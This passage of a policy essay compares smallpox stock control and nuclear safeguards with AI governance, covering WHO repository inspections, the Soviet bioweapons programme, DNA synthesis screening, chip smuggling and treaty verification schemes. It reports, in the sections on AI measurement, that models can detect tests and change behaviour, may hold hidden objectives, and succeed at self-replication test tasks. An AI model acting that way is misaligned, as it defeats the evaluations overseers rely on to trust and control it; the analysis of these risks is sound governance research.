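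A government inquiry concluded that Parker had caught a strain that Bedson's team was handling that July, and that it had probably reached her through a service duct. Safety officials prosecuted the university but could not prove the route, so the court acquitted it. WHO had already told Bedson that his laboratory did not meet WHO safety standards, and he was hurrying to finish his experiments before the laboratory closed at the end of the year. In 1973, an infected laboratory worker in London had started an outbreak that killed two people.

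### From about 75 laboratories to two

In the mid-1970s about 75 laboratories told WHO that they held variola virus. WHO asked them to destroy their samples or send them to a few well-protected centres. It could not force anyone to comply, but Parker's death made governments more willing. By the end of 1983 only the CDC in Atlanta and a Soviet institute in Moscow officially held live virus. In 1994 Russia moved the Moscow collection to VECTOR, a state research centre near Novosibirsk in Siberia.

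WHO relied on what each laboratory declared, and nobody searched for samples that a laboratory had missed or kept back. Counting stocks is also much less useful for a virus than for uranium, because a laboratory can grow more virus from a single hidden vial, whereas a hidden kilogram of uranium does not increase.

### Inspections and research permits

Under a 2007 World Health Assembly resolution, WHO in principle inspects both sites every two years. According to WHO's *Variola virus repository safety inspections*, the inspectors are independent experts who usually visit after the laboratory has been shut down and decontaminated for annual maintenance, so that they can enter areas hard to reach while staff handle live virus. WHO publishes their reports after removing sensitive details.

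The inspectors check safety and security, including staff training and emergency plans. They do not search the rest of the country for hidden virus, and WHO cannot close a laboratory that falls short. After its 2017 visit to Atlanta, WHO gave the CDC 30 days to produce a plan for improvements and stressed that the CDC remained responsible for the virus (WHO, 2017).

The visits have not always been on time. WHO's *Biosafety inspection reports* show a gap of more than four and a half years at VECTOR, from February 2019 to October 2023, which included the pandemic. In September 2019, a gas explosion during building work there injured a worker. Russian officials said the room had contained no dangerous organisms. WHO's inspectors did not return until four years after the explosion, and they visited again in November 2025.

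The United States left WHO on 22 January 2026, blaming WHO's handling of COVID-19 and what it called political influence by member states, according to CDC's *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026). In a letter released by the Office of Senator Kaine (2026), 20 senators asked whether the US government would still accept WHO's inspections and whether CDC staff could keep taking part in inspections in Russia. They warned that Russia might stop complying if the United States did.

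The CDC did admit WHO's inspectors that spring. WHO (2026) reported that the inspectors found nothing that needed immediate correction but asked for a follow-up plan. So the American government still accepts inspection in practice, but no longer has a vote in the Assembly that sets the rules.

WHO also controls research on the live virus. Its Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research, created in 1999, reviews each proposal, and WHO staff then approve or reject it. They approved ten continuing projects in 2018, according to a 2019 WHO report. WHO told an American scientific panel that the programme for 2020–2023 included sequencing the full genomes of 40 virus samples at the CDC and 50 at VECTOR.

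The committee has sometimes recommended more than governments would accept. In 2004 it recommended letting researchers insert a fluorescent marker gene into variola to help test drugs (Miller, *7 recommendations on smallpox*). Campaigners and some governments objected, and WHO did not allow the work. WHO's rules now forbid any genetic engineering of the virus.

### Forty years of postponed destruction

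The Assembly has agreed several times that the remaining virus should go, but it has never carried out the decision.

| Year | Decision on the remaining virus |
|---|---|
| 1990 | WHO's expert committee recommends destruction by the end of 1993. |
| 1996 | The Assembly sets a new date, June 1999. |
| 1999 | The Assembly allows the two laboratories to keep the virus until 2002 at the latest. |
| 2002 | The Assembly extends this and sets no new date. |
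| 2011 | The Assembly repeats that the virus should be destroyed, but cannot agree when. |
| 2014, 2016, 2019 | Members discuss the question again and set no date. |
| 2024 | The Assembly endorses keeping the virus for research. |

The 1993 destruction date depended on scientists sequencing the virus's genome first, to keep a record of it. The condition in the 2002 resolution (copy from the National Library of Medicine) was much looser. It asked for time-limited research but set no destruction date until the results allowed members to agree on one. Any large group of opponents could then delay destruction indefinitely.

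Dawn described the 2011 debate as "stormy". CPHI Online's *WHO Meeting Decides to Delay Smallpox Demolition* reports that 27 countries backed the United States, which wanted to keep the virus, and seven backed Iran, which led the opposition.

According to WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)*, the 2024 Assembly endorsed the consensus of WHO's advisers that the two laboratories should keep the virus, rather than just agreeing to another delay. WHO plans another review in 2029, or sooner if necessary. The 2025 Assembly received only a progress report.

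### Should the two laboratories destroy it?

Supporters of destruction first point to the danger of an accident or theft. The chance in any one year may be tiny, but it continues as long as the virus exists, and immunity has fallen since countries stopped routine vaccination around 1980. They also argue that destroying the samples would end the privilege of two governments that hold the virus while everyone else shares the risk. Thailand's delegate told WHO's Executive Board in January 2024 that governments that want to keep the stocks should pay to make new vaccines and drugs cheap for developing countries, according to WHO's *Provisional summary record of the eleventh meeting* (2024).

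Donald Henderson, who had led the eradication programme, wanted the virus destroyed for another reason. If no laboratory could hold it legally, anyone found with it would clearly be guilty of a serious crime. At present a government caught with an undeclared sample could still claim to be doing research, though it would be breaking WHO's rules.

The United States and Russia reply that the world is not ready for an outbreak. At the same meeting, the American delegate argued for keeping the virus until countries had better drugs, tests and vaccines, and the Russian delegate called for more antiviral drugs that work in different ways. They are worried about a hidden stock, an accident or a deliberate release somewhere else, and destroying the official samples would not protect anyone against those.

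How much researchers need live variola depends on what they are developing. Smallpox vaccine contains a different, much milder virus. In 2018 most of WHO's advisers thought new vaccines needed no work on live variola beyond the studies they had already approved. They were divided over whether diagnostic tests needed more. Most thought developing antiviral drugs still required the live virus, and they particularly wanted a second drug that worked differently from tecovirimat, which American regulators had approved that July.

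American regulators approved such a drug, brincidofovir, in 2021. NIOCH-14, the Russian drug approved in 2022, turns into tecovirimat in the body, so it adds less protection against resistance. WHO told the 2025 Assembly that patients on long courses of tecovirimat had, in rare cases, developed resistant infections. It also said its advisers wanted both laboratories to keep looking for drugs.

Drug resistance is a good reason to want several drugs, but it is hard to say when there will be enough. Experiments with live variola also cannot show whether a drug works in people, because no one has smallpox anymore. Regulators approved tecovirimat largely because it protected animals infected with related viruses.

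Since 2022, supporters of keeping the virus have had a new argument in mpox, a milder disease caused by a relative of variola. Between 2022 and 2024, 128 countries reported 124,753 confirmed cases and 272 deaths. Doctors already had a vaccine and a drug to try because governments had prepared for smallpox. The head of WHO's emergencies programme told the Executive Board that before these outbreaks, WHO had been under pressure to cut its work on this family of viruses. The delegate of the Comoros, speaking for Africa's member states, supported further research on antiviral drugs.

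This is a better argument for smallpox research in general than for keeping live variola. The mpox vaccine contains a weakened form of vaccinia, the virus used in smallpox vaccines. In a trial in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, tecovirimat did not heal mpox patients' sores faster than a placebo. Switzerland asked WHO to discuss mpox and smallpox separately because they need very different surveillance and research.

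The case for destroying the remaining smallpox samples was stronger in the 1990s, when they were the only practical source of the virus. Keeping them now has modest benefits, but destroying them would remove only some of the danger.

### The Soviet weapon

While the Soviet Union was supporting the eradication campaign, its military was developing smallpox as a weapon. In 1971 ten people caught the disease in Aralsk, a port on the Aral Sea, and three died. The government did not tell WHO. Decades later, a retired Soviet general said the outbreak came from a weapons test on a nearby island, though the report Soviet doctors wrote at the time did not establish this.

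The programme grew after the Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention. From the early 1970s, a network of institutes called Biopreparat, which included VECTOR, worked on weapons while presenting itself as a civilian drug and vaccine business. After the success against smallpox, countries stopped vaccinating, which made their people easier to infect and the weapon more attractive.

Western governments learned about Biopreparat mainly from people who had worked there. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Leningrad institute, defected to Britain in 1989. American and British officials pressed Mikhail Gorbachev, and in January 1991 he let their experts visit four sites, including VECTOR. A staff member there told David Kelly, one of the British visitors, that the laboratory was working with smallpox, but senior officials then denied it. WHO had authorised the Soviet Union to keep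 the virus only in Moscow, so any work on live virus at VECTOR also broke that arrangement.

Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, moved to the United States in 1992. In his 1999 memoir, he wrote that the Soviet military had kept about 20 tons of smallpox virus ready for weapons, grown from a strain that Soviet doctors had brought back from India in 1967. The tonnage depends largely on his word, but President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the country had continued a biological weapons programme in breach of the treaty.

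Russia then agreed to let American and British experts visit more sites, but the visits ended within a few years, and Russia never let them into its military laboratories. WHO's inspectors visit the official repository at VECTOR, but they cannot determine from it whether the army destroyed everything it had made.

### Why the biological weapons treaty has no inspectors

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969. His advisers thought the weapons were unreliable and that the country could depend on its nuclear arsenal. Governments could therefore agree on a ban quickly, but only a simple one, because the Soviet Union opposed inspections on its soil. Many Western officials also doubted that inspections would work, because the same equipment can make a vaccine or a weapon and can be hidden in a small building.

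The Biological Weapons Convention, which entered into force in 1975, lets a member complain to the UN Security Council if it suspects a breach, but the Soviet Union could have vetoed any investigation of itself. No member filed a formal complaint of this kind until 2022, when Russia accused the United States and Ukraine of running weapons laboratories. The Council rejected Russia's request for an inquiry.

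After the Soviet programme came to light, members spent six years negotiating a protocol to add inspections. Tibor Tóth, the Hungarian diplomat who led the talks, presented a full draft in 2001. Countries would have declared certain laboratories and vaccine plants, and a new organisation would have occasionally visited them. Members could also have asked for an investigation of a suspicious site.

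The United States, which had the largest biotechnology industry, rejected the draft that July, and the other members did not go ahead without it. In December the United States proposed ending the negotiators' mandate, and the treaty's review conference adjourned for a year.

The American objection that a determined cheat would escape inspection was partly right, because a visit to a declared vaccine plant would not have revealed a secret military laboratory. But VECTOR was a large, openly acknowledged institute, and a single visit in 1991 produced evidence that satellites had not. Occasional inspections would probably have made a programme on the Soviet scale, with tens of thousands of employees, harder to hide, but they would have been much less useful against a small team with a few vials.

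Members now exchange voluntary reports, with help from a handful of staff in Geneva. In 2022 the members set up a working group to consider verification again.

### Forgotten vials

In the summer of 2014 a scientist from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found old boxes of vials in a cold-storage room at the National Institutes of Health, near Washington. The laboratory was taking an inventory before a move, according to Pink Sheet's *Smallpox Discovery Prompts FDA Action Plan; Move To White Oak Unchanged*. Sixteen of the vials had smallpox labels or looked as if they might contain the virus. The CDC found the virus in six, still alive after several decades. One of the strains was new to science. The CDC later destroyed the vials with WHO witnesses present.

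Nobody seems to have hidden the vials on purpose. The American government had told WHO in good faith that the CDC held the country's only live samples, but this was wrong for about 30 years. Other old freezers may hold more, most likely in countries that once had smallpox laboratories. There have also been false alarms. In 2021, a worker found vials marked "smallpox" at a vaccine company's site in Pennsylvania, but they contained only the vaccine virus.

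### Horsepox and what it changed

In 2016 Canadian researchers told WHO's advisers that they had made horsepox, a relative of variola, from synthetic DNA. They published the work, which reportedly cost about $100,000, in January 2018. Horsepox is not known to be a serious danger to people, and the researchers said they wanted to develop a safer smallpox vaccine.

Their work showed that destroying samples of the virus would no longer rule out smallpox's return. WHO's specialists had concluded in 2015 that this risk had increased. Critics thought the possible vaccine did not justify publishing the experiment, especially as safer vaccines already existed. The researchers replied that work on other viruses had already shown that such synthesis was possible.

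Scientists had published complete variola genomes by 1994, partly because WHO wanted a record before it destroyed the samples. Destroying the virus on the original timetable would therefore have left the genome sequences available. The People's Health Movement, a network of health campaigners, has the dates wrong when it says that synthesis would not be a risk if governments had destroyed the virus in 1996, before anyone had sequenced it.

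The possibility of synthesizing the smallpox virus supports arguments on both sides of the debate over destroying the remaining virus stocks. Countries have more reason to prepare for an outbreak if someone could recreate the virus. But storing it now is also less necessary if scientists could recreate it for an urgent and legitimate purpose.

Preparing for an outbreak requires more than monitoring the two laboratories that officially hold the virus. In Think Global Health's *Smallpox Biosecurity in a New Era of Technology*, the health lawyer Lawrence Gostin and his co-authors argue that doctors everywhere must be able to recognise the disease and countries must be able to make vaccines quickly near an outbreak. In 2019 the world had an estimated 600 to 700 million doses of smallpox vaccine, enough for less than a tenth of its population. WHO planned to vaccinate patients' contacts and emergency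 workers, as in the eradication campaign, so it might not need a dose for everyone.

### Limits on DNA

WHO's rules also cover variola's genetic material. No laboratory except the two repositories may hold more than 20 percent of the virus's genome, and nobody may try to produce live virus from DNA. South Africa kept DNA fragments after giving up its live virus, then destroyed them in front of witnesses in January 2014.

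These are recommendations that governments should put into their own laws. The United States punishes unauthorised possession of variola with at least 25 years in prison. Other countries' laws vary, and WHO has no inspectors to enforce the DNA limit in ordinary laboratories. Variola's genome sequences are public. Russia's delegate asked in 2024 for measures against their illegal use, but governments cannot recall copies that people may already have made.

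Companies that make DNA to order provide another check. Many compare each order with the genomes of dangerous organisms and confirm who the customer is. Several large firms formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 to apply common rules. If an order resembles variola, a trained employee should investigate, and the company can refuse the order or alert the authorities.

Much of this screening is voluntary. It costs money, and companies that skip it can offer lower prices and faster delivery. In 2024 the White House adopted a policy that would have required researchers with federal funding to buy only from companies that screen their orders. In May 2025 President Trump told officials to revise or replace it. A rule tied to federal grants would not cover private buyers, and a national rule cannot bind suppliers abroad.

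## How well does the comparison with AI hold?

Governments cannot recall the published genome of the smallpox virus, and they could not recall a published AI model either. The chips used to train a model are more like the centrifuges in an enrichment plant. A useful comparison has to treat the chips separately from the files and methods developers create with them.

| Feature | Fissile material | Variola virus | AI chips | Model weights and algorithms |
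|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce physical input | Enrichment plants or reactors | None beyond a sample and a laboratory | Factories that few companies can build | Many chips to train a model, few to run it |
| Ease of copying | Impossible | Easy in a laboratory; the genome copies like any file | Impossible without the factory | Almost free |
| Civilian value | Electricity, medicine | Medical research | Very large | Very large |
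| Owners | Mostly governments | Officially, two government laboratories | Mostly a few large companies | Companies, or anyone once published |
| Speed of change | Almost none | Little in the virus, much in DNA synthesis | A new generation every year or two | Months |
| Visibility of harm | Unmistakable | A rash on nearly every patient | None directly | Often gradual or hard to trace |
| Agreement on the danger | Wide since 1945 | Almost complete | Disputed | Disputed |

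### Counting chips

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) compares training a model to enriching uranium. Both are slow and expensive, and both need equipment that governments can track. Chips may be easier to control at the source, because some steps in making advanced chips depend on a single company, while each of the dual-use goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between six and 59 manufacturers.

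Outsiders can already estimate how many AI chips exist. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the world's AI computing capacity at the equivalent of more than 15 million Nvidia H100s, a chip released in 2022. This figure relies on financial reports and analysts' estimates because exact sales numbers are often missing, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. The IAEA has much firmer figures for nuclear material because governments declare their stocks and inspectors measure samples.

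Smugglers get chips past the existing controls. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026), American prosecutors accuse a company owner of sending restricted servers to China while claiming the customers were in Malaysia and Singapore. Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* describes another case, in which the accused allegedly used a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers from real servers to dummies. American officials reportedly think smugglers have brought at least 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips into China. Nvidia replies that Chinese buyers don't need to smuggle its chips because Chinese chips have improved.

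That number is less than 1 percent of Epoch's total, though the two figures count chips differently. But a small percentage can still be a large amount, as with the plutonium at a large reprocessing plant. If 10,000 chips can train a model in 17 days, 115,000 similar chips working together could do it in a day and a half, or finish a training run 100 times larger in about five months. The smuggled chips are probably spread over many sites, which would make one huge run difficult.

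Chips are also harder for customs officers to detect than uranium. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that chips are not radioactive, so radiation detectors at a border cannot pick them up.

### Copying weights and algorithms

Stolen plans for a nuclear weapon have limited use because the thief still needs fissile material. Sastry and colleagues find no nuclear parallel to the release of model weights, which lets someone with moderate skill skip the expensive training. Chip controls therefore protect much better against someone training a new model than against someone stealing an existing one.

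Algorithms, including the methods for training a model, can also leak. In a 2022 study, the philosopher Toby Ord looked at how Soviet spies penetrated the American bomb project. According to Hatz's review of research on AI and nuclear history, Ord concluded that even with wartime levels of security, the main ideas behind advanced AI would get out and rival teams would stay close behind.

Better algorithms also reduce the number of chips a developer needs. If improvements halve the computing power required for a given ability every year, an ability that takes 10,000 chips today would take about 310 in five years. The amount of uranium needed for a bomb has not shrunk nearly as fast. To prevent the same ability from spreading, regulators would have to keep lowering a limit on the computing power used for training, and the limit would eventually cover fairly ordinary computers.

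Sastry and colleagues suggest that controls on computing power may affect when an AI ability spreads and who gets it, but not whether it spreads. A delay is still valuable if governments use it to prepare, but most supporters of nuclear non-proliferation hope for more than a delay.

### Where the virus is the closer match

Researchers have written very little about smallpox as a precedent for AI, so the similarity between virus stocks and model weights is an inference from how each spreads.

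Smallpox and an AI model's weights can both spread widely after a single escape, whereas stolen uranium can make only a limited number of bombs. One infected person could start an epidemic, and the National Academies' *Future State of Smallpox Medical Countermeasures* (2024) lists falling immunity among the reasons the risk has changed since eradication. Once someone has posted a model's weights online, deleting the original does not remove the copies. The NPT has survived North Korea's bomb, but an agreement to keep a model's weights secret could fail completely after one leak.

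Leaked model weights could also be harder to contain than smallpox, because a copied file produces no visible sign like the smallpox rash and nobody can trace everyone who has a copy.

Destroying every copy of a virus or an AI model can also leave behind the knowledge of how to make it. *Darwin Turing Dawkins*, a work on evolution, describes smallpox as having found "a second host" now that its genome sequence is available online. Even if every vial of the virus were destroyed, someone could try to recreate it from the sequence with a machine that makes DNA. Similarly, if every developer deleted a dangerous model's weights, someone with enough chips could try to train it again using methods that remain in published papers and in people's memories. Governments would therefore still have to watch the suppliers of DNA-making machines and chips.

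Remaking a large AI model is, for now, much more expensive than remaking a virus. The horsepox experiment reportedly cost about $100,000. An order of 27 servers in the California indictment came to about $7.6 million. At that price, with the usual eight chips per server, 10,000 chips would cost around $350 million, though a developer could rent them for less. The physical barrier is stronger for AI than for the virus, but cheaper training would weaken it.

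The comparison has other limits. The smallpox virus spreads between people without anyone's help, while a model's weights do nothing until someone runs them on a suitable computer. That could change if models learned to copy themselves. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) cites a finding by the British government's AI Security Institute that leading models succeeded in more than 60 percent of attempts at test tasks related to self-replication. The institute still considered real-world replication unlikely under current conditions. A stolen model also becomes outdated as better ones appear, while the smallpox virus is at least as dangerous now as in 1977.

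### Value, ownership and agreement

Eradicating smallpox was politically easier than limiting AI would be, because nobody wanted the disease. The virologist Wolfgang Joklik argued that the remaining virus was too valuable to destroy, but its value lies in research, and few people outside that research would lose anything if it were destroyed. Millions of people use AI, so even a well-designed limit would have drawbacks for them.

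Nuclear technology falls between these cases. It has civilian uses, but inspectors can learn something about a plant's purpose from how highly it enriches uranium, because ordinary power stations do not need uranium enriched to 90 percent. AI has no comparable scale, since the same model can help a programmer repair a network or a criminal break into one.

Governments control nuclear weapons, while private companies own most AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the computing power it tracked at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. This concentration would leave inspectors with fewer companies to deal with. But most leading developers use chips they do not own, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, so ownership records would not show who is training what. Private ownership need not prevent a treaty, since inspectors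 already visit private chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

Agreement on the danger is harder to replace. Hiroshima showed everyone what a nuclear bomb does. With AI, McNamara expects governments to struggle to decide which dangers should come first, since disinformation, unemployment and loss of human control are all concerns. But the Baruch Plan of 1946 failed despite a shared sense of danger, so a clear AI disaster might lead governments to negotiate without reaching an agreement.

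### What researchers use the nuclear analogy for

Researchers keep using the nuclear comparison despite these many differences. Hatz searched two academic databases, Scopus and Web of Science, a collection of preprints, and the wider web for English-language works. She combined terms such as "arms control" and "IAEA" with "artificial intelligence", read the titles, abstracts and introductions, and followed up references. She kept 43 works that were mainly about AI risk or governance and drew explicitly on nuclear experience. She left out works that barely examined a nuclear case, made no recommendations, or only proposed applying existing law to particular uses of AI, such as weapons.

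Hatz sorts them into four problem areas:

- **The early development of a powerful technology.** Zaidi and Dafoe's history of the Baruch Plan belongs here.
- **Security and strategy.** One proposal adapts nuclear deterrence, with states threatening to sabotage a rival's attempt to dominate through AI.
- **International institutions and agreements.** The IAEA is the most common model, and most of the analyses also stress its limits.
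- **Domestic safety rules.** These works look to the regulation of nuclear power stations, including liability for accidents and the reporting of near-misses.

Her main finding is that the comparison can be useful even though it doesn't provide a template. Ideas such as deterrence help researchers describe how rivals behave, even where AI rivals would behave differently from nuclear ones. The failure of the Baruch Plan is a warning against proposals that lock in one country's lead. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report widens the range of options, because it shows that officials once seriously proposed an international monopoly that would sound utopian today. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), similarly treats precedents as evidence that a measure is feasible, but not that it will work.

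Hatz is right that a precedent that makes a poor model can still be a good warning. But if similarities provide models and differences provide warnings, almost any comparison will count as useful, and readers still have to work out which lessons to trust. Her selection also favours people who thought the comparison worth making, so the figure of 43 does not measure how widely experts accept it.

### Does AI's generality defeat the comparison?

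The political scientist Michael Horowitz and the analyst Lauren Kahn think the nuclear comparison does more harm than good. In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), they argue that AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a weapon, that it has no scarce input equivalent to fissile material, and that its strategic value increases gradually, whereas even a crude nuclear bomb transforms a country's position. They prefer to build on bodies like the International Civil Aviation Organization that set standards for widely used technologies.

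The generality of AI is a convincing objection to non-proliferation rules for all AI, since spam filters and programs that read X-rays don't need international inspectors. It is a weaker objection to rules that cover only the largest training runs, because those rules would not affect most AI. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues for international controls on frontier AI and points out that large data centres are easy to detect. But the most capable models are general-purpose too, so limiting their training could delay medical research as well as cyberattacks.

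The argument about scarce inputs is a bigger problem for frontier rules. Horowitz and Kahn cite chip smuggling, expect Chinese companies to catch up, and note that better algorithms can do more with fewer chips. They describe the non-proliferation system as an export cartel, which works only if outsiders cannot get the goods elsewhere. But they overstate the contrast with uranium. Many countries, including North Korea, have uranium ore, and the main obstacle is processing it.

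Chinese chip-making would also be less of a threat to a reciprocal agreement than to an export cartel. If the United States and China both accepted a limit on training, neither would need to keep chips from the other, though each would need a way to check the other's data centres.

Limits can still be useful when value differs by degree, though it is hard to decide where to set them. The SALT and START treaties capped forces that also differed by degree, so arms control may be a better model here than a treaty against acquiring a weapon. Horowitz and Kahn concede that superintelligence might give its first owner a lasting advantage, which would make AI more like nuclear weapons, but they call the idea ambiguous and unproven.

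The objection about open models is harder to answer. If freely available models only slightly behind the best ones are good enough for most crimes and military tasks, rules for frontier models will miss much of the danger. This is a serious weakness in a frontier treaty meant to prevent ordinary misuse, but it matters less if the aim is to prevent dangers that only the most capable systems could pose, such as an AI that people can no longer control. The objections therefore defeat a general "NPT for AI" but leave room for a narrower agreement on frontier training, as long as that training still needs large numbers of chips.

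### What an AI agency could not measure

An AI agency modelled on the IAEA would lack much of what makes the IAEA's findings credible. Rost judged the IAEA and five AI governance arrangements against six criteria from political theory. He rated the IAEA strong on accountability because its inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotopes. He acknowledges that the ratings are his own judgement, but the point about measurement does not depend on them.

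A test can show that an AI model has a dangerous ability, but a test that finds no such ability does not prove it is absent, because the testers may have prompted the model in the wrong way. Rost also cites research in which models detected, with up to 80 percent accuracy, that they were being tested, and he notes that models can adjust their behaviour when they detect a test. By contrast, a uranium sample gives the same reading whether or not the operator expects an inspection.

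Statistical testing can help only up to a point. If a model gives no dangerous answers in 3,000 randomly chosen tests, testers can be about 95 percent confident that it would give them in fewer than 1 in 1,000 similar cases. A model that handles a million such requests a day could still give nearly 1,000 dangerous answers daily. The estimate also applies only to randomly chosen requests, whereas an attacker keeps trying until one works.

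*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026) concludes that behavioural tests cannot establish that a model has no hidden objectives or that its most dangerous abilities stay within limits. Researchers are trying to answer these questions by examining models' internal workings, but Fujimoto and Benz think these methods are not yet mature enough to produce evidence that experts everywhere would accept.

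Rost adds that nuclear inspectors do not have to be as capable as what they inspect, while people who check an AI's abilities do. This is too strong as a general rule, since a mathematician can often check a proof that she could not have found. But many dangerous abilities do not produce answers that are as easy to check as a proof, and checking a correct answer does not reveal abilities that a model has not shown.

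The IAEA cannot prove a complete absence either, but it can estimate how likely inspectors are to notice if a bomb's worth of nuclear material disappears from a declared plant. An AI agency could make similar estimates for chips, electricity and running time. Those estimates would help it enforce a limit on the size of training runs, but not a ban on models with a particular dangerous ability.

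## Could an AI treaty be verified?

To verify an agreement limiting large training runs, inspectors would need to establish that declared data centres are doing the work their owners describe and that no other large collection of AI chips is in use. The IAEA faces the same two problems with declared and secret nuclear plants.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that favours a halt to the most advanced AI work, notes in its *Summary* (2026) that it would also help to know what the trained models can do. This is harder because, as Fujimoto and Benz point out, AI has no equivalent of the physical measurements that arms inspectors rely on. Most proposals therefore concentrate on the computing.

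Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research institute RAND, divide the job into four checks:

- The declared work took place as described.
- That work kept to the rules.
- The declared data centres did no other large job on the side.
- No large data centre, or large group of scattered chips, is missing from the declarations.

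A verification system is only about as good as its weakest area. If inspectors have a 90 percent chance of catching a violation in three of these areas and a 20 percent chance in the fourth, a careful government will cheat in the fourth. "Large" here means thousands of advanced chips running for several months. That threshold spares universities and small companies from inspection, but leaves small-scale uses of a powerful model mostly unchecked.

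### The argument from nuclear inspection

Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* dates the search for technical ways to check claims about AI to a 2020 paper by researchers from companies, universities and think tanks, published a month before the language model GPT-3 came out. Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) seems to be the first close comparison with nuclear inspection. It examines rules on training models with thousands of specialised chips, and how mechanisms built into the chips could be used to check those rules. Baker credits this method to Yonadav Shavit, who proposed that chips regularly save snapshots of a model's weights during training so that inspectors could later reconstruct what the owner had done.

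For each likely obstacle, Baker looks for a nuclear treaty that overcame one as serious. Chip owners will fear spies, but nearly every country has told the IAEA where its nuclear plants are, and the superpowers told each other where their missile bases were. Inspections cost money and interrupt work, but he roughly calculates that the direct cost would be no higher than that of nuclear safeguards if the rules cover only large data centres. Governments also lack laws and precedents for AI inspection, but the strongest nuclear systems all grew out of weaker ones, and the superpowers inspected medium-range missiles before they allowed inspection of long-range ones. He therefore recommends starting early with a limited system that governments can expand quickly.

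Baker also finds no known major failure in the strongest verification system of each kind: the IAEA's inspections under the Additional Protocol, the missile treaties with on-site visits, and the network that monitors for nuclear tests. But very few governments are known to have tried serious cheating under any of them, and Baker describes the Additional Protocol as nearly untested against secret plants. His precedents also come from different treaties, while an AI treaty might have to overcome all the obstacles at once. He admits that governments would probably accept less expense and intrusion for AI than they did for nuclear weapons, at least until they take the danger more seriously.

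### Six sources of evidence

Baker and colleagues describe six "layers" of verification. Each could in principle cover all four checks, so one layer might catch what another missed.

| Layer | What it could detect | How ready it is | What it reveals to the inspector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | Jobs that differ from the declaration, using records that the chips sign | Basic versions are on sale, but probably not secure against a government | Potentially all code and data, unless encryption limits the inspector to test results |
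| Taps on the network between chips | Data traffic that does not fit the declared job | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware | Samples of the traffic, unless sealed equipment analyses them |
| Physical sensors | Power use or heat that the declared jobs cannot explain | Could fit existing chips, but the analysis has unsolved problems | Little directly, though developers must also submit work for re-running |
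| Whistleblower programmes | Anything that staff know | Could start soon | What staff report, within agreed limits |
| Staff interviews | Contradictions and slips | Could start soon | Answers to agreed questions, and perhaps more by accident |
| National intelligence | Hidden sites and false declarations | Already in use | Whatever spies can obtain |

The chip layer would give the fullest view. A feature called secure boot makes a chip run only approved system software, and that software could keep a signed record of every job. "Confidential computing" lets two parties feed encrypted data into a program they have both examined and see only the result. The British government's AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot project with the AI company Anthropic. But researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken such features, and manufacturers usually cannot fix a hardware flaw after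 making the chip.

With physical sensors, inspectors don't have to trust the chips, but they would need a second test to learn which job the chips were doing. They could re-run a few stretches of training from snapshots the developer saved and check whether they get roughly the same weights. If the developer had falsified 50 of a training run's 1,000 stretches, inspectors who re-ran 60 at random would have about a 95 percent chance of picking at least one false stretch. They might not recognise it, because a developer may be able to fake a stretch that passes the test. Researchers are still working on ways to prevent this.

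The sensors would also help inspectors account for all the computing in a building, but measurement error causes the same problem as in a plutonium plant. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 chips and the inspectors' estimate of its total work is accurate to 2 percent. The work of 2,000 chips could go unnoticed within that margin of error. If each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the 2,000 chips would complete about 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations in a year, enough for a very large training run.

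The verification layers that depend on people need the least new technology. OpenAI's GPT-4 paper credits 287 people and Google's Gemini paper credits 1,254, so a secret project on that scale would need many people to keep quiet. But a government could rely on a small, loyal team instead, which could shrink further as AI takes over more of the research.

### Testing a model without seeing it

An inspector might have to run tests on a model that its owner will not show to anyone. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, propose a way to do this:

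1. While a data centre works, trusted equipment calculates a short digital fingerprint of the code, data and weights in use. The fingerprint does not reveal them, but any change to them would produce a different one.
2. The developer later sends the encrypted originals to a neutral data centre that both governments have built, inspected and guarded together.
3. Computers there recalculate the fingerprint to confirm that these are the files the developer really used.
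4. They run the inspectors' secret tests on the files and release only the results.

The fingerprints could come from confidential computing features in the chips or from separate devices in the network. New features inside advanced chips would take years to spread, and nobody can examine such a chip completely without destroying it. Separate devices can use simpler chips from older factories, where both sides could watch production. Harack and colleagues think engineers might design, build and install some of these devices within months.

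They judge that governments could not verify rules on data-centre computing today, but could after five years of serious effort. For AI in weapons and other mobile devices, they expect only limited verification even then. Their estimate already assumes that developers can train models across many small sites and that algorithms improve quickly. Baker and colleagues sound more cautious. They expect that people could get round both the chip features and the separate devices until research makes substantial progress. The two views are compatible, because the five-year estimate depends on that research succeeding. Harack and colleagues say that a realistic plan for the neutral data centre still needs to be developed.

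### IAEA tools and their AI counterparts

Krawec examined 24 of the IAEA's tools and asked what each would look like for AI. She considered how hard each AI version would be to build, whether it would need international cooperation, who would want it and how long it would take. The first three rows below give her ratings, and the other rows list counterparts that Baker and colleagues discuss.

| IAEA tool | AI counterpart | Prospects |
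|---|---|---|
| Database of news, papers and other open sources | Public database of model releases, research, patents and chip shipments | High; independent researchers could build it without permission |
| Voluntary reports by governments | Companies publish more about computing use, outside audits and misuse | Medium; depends on willing companies |
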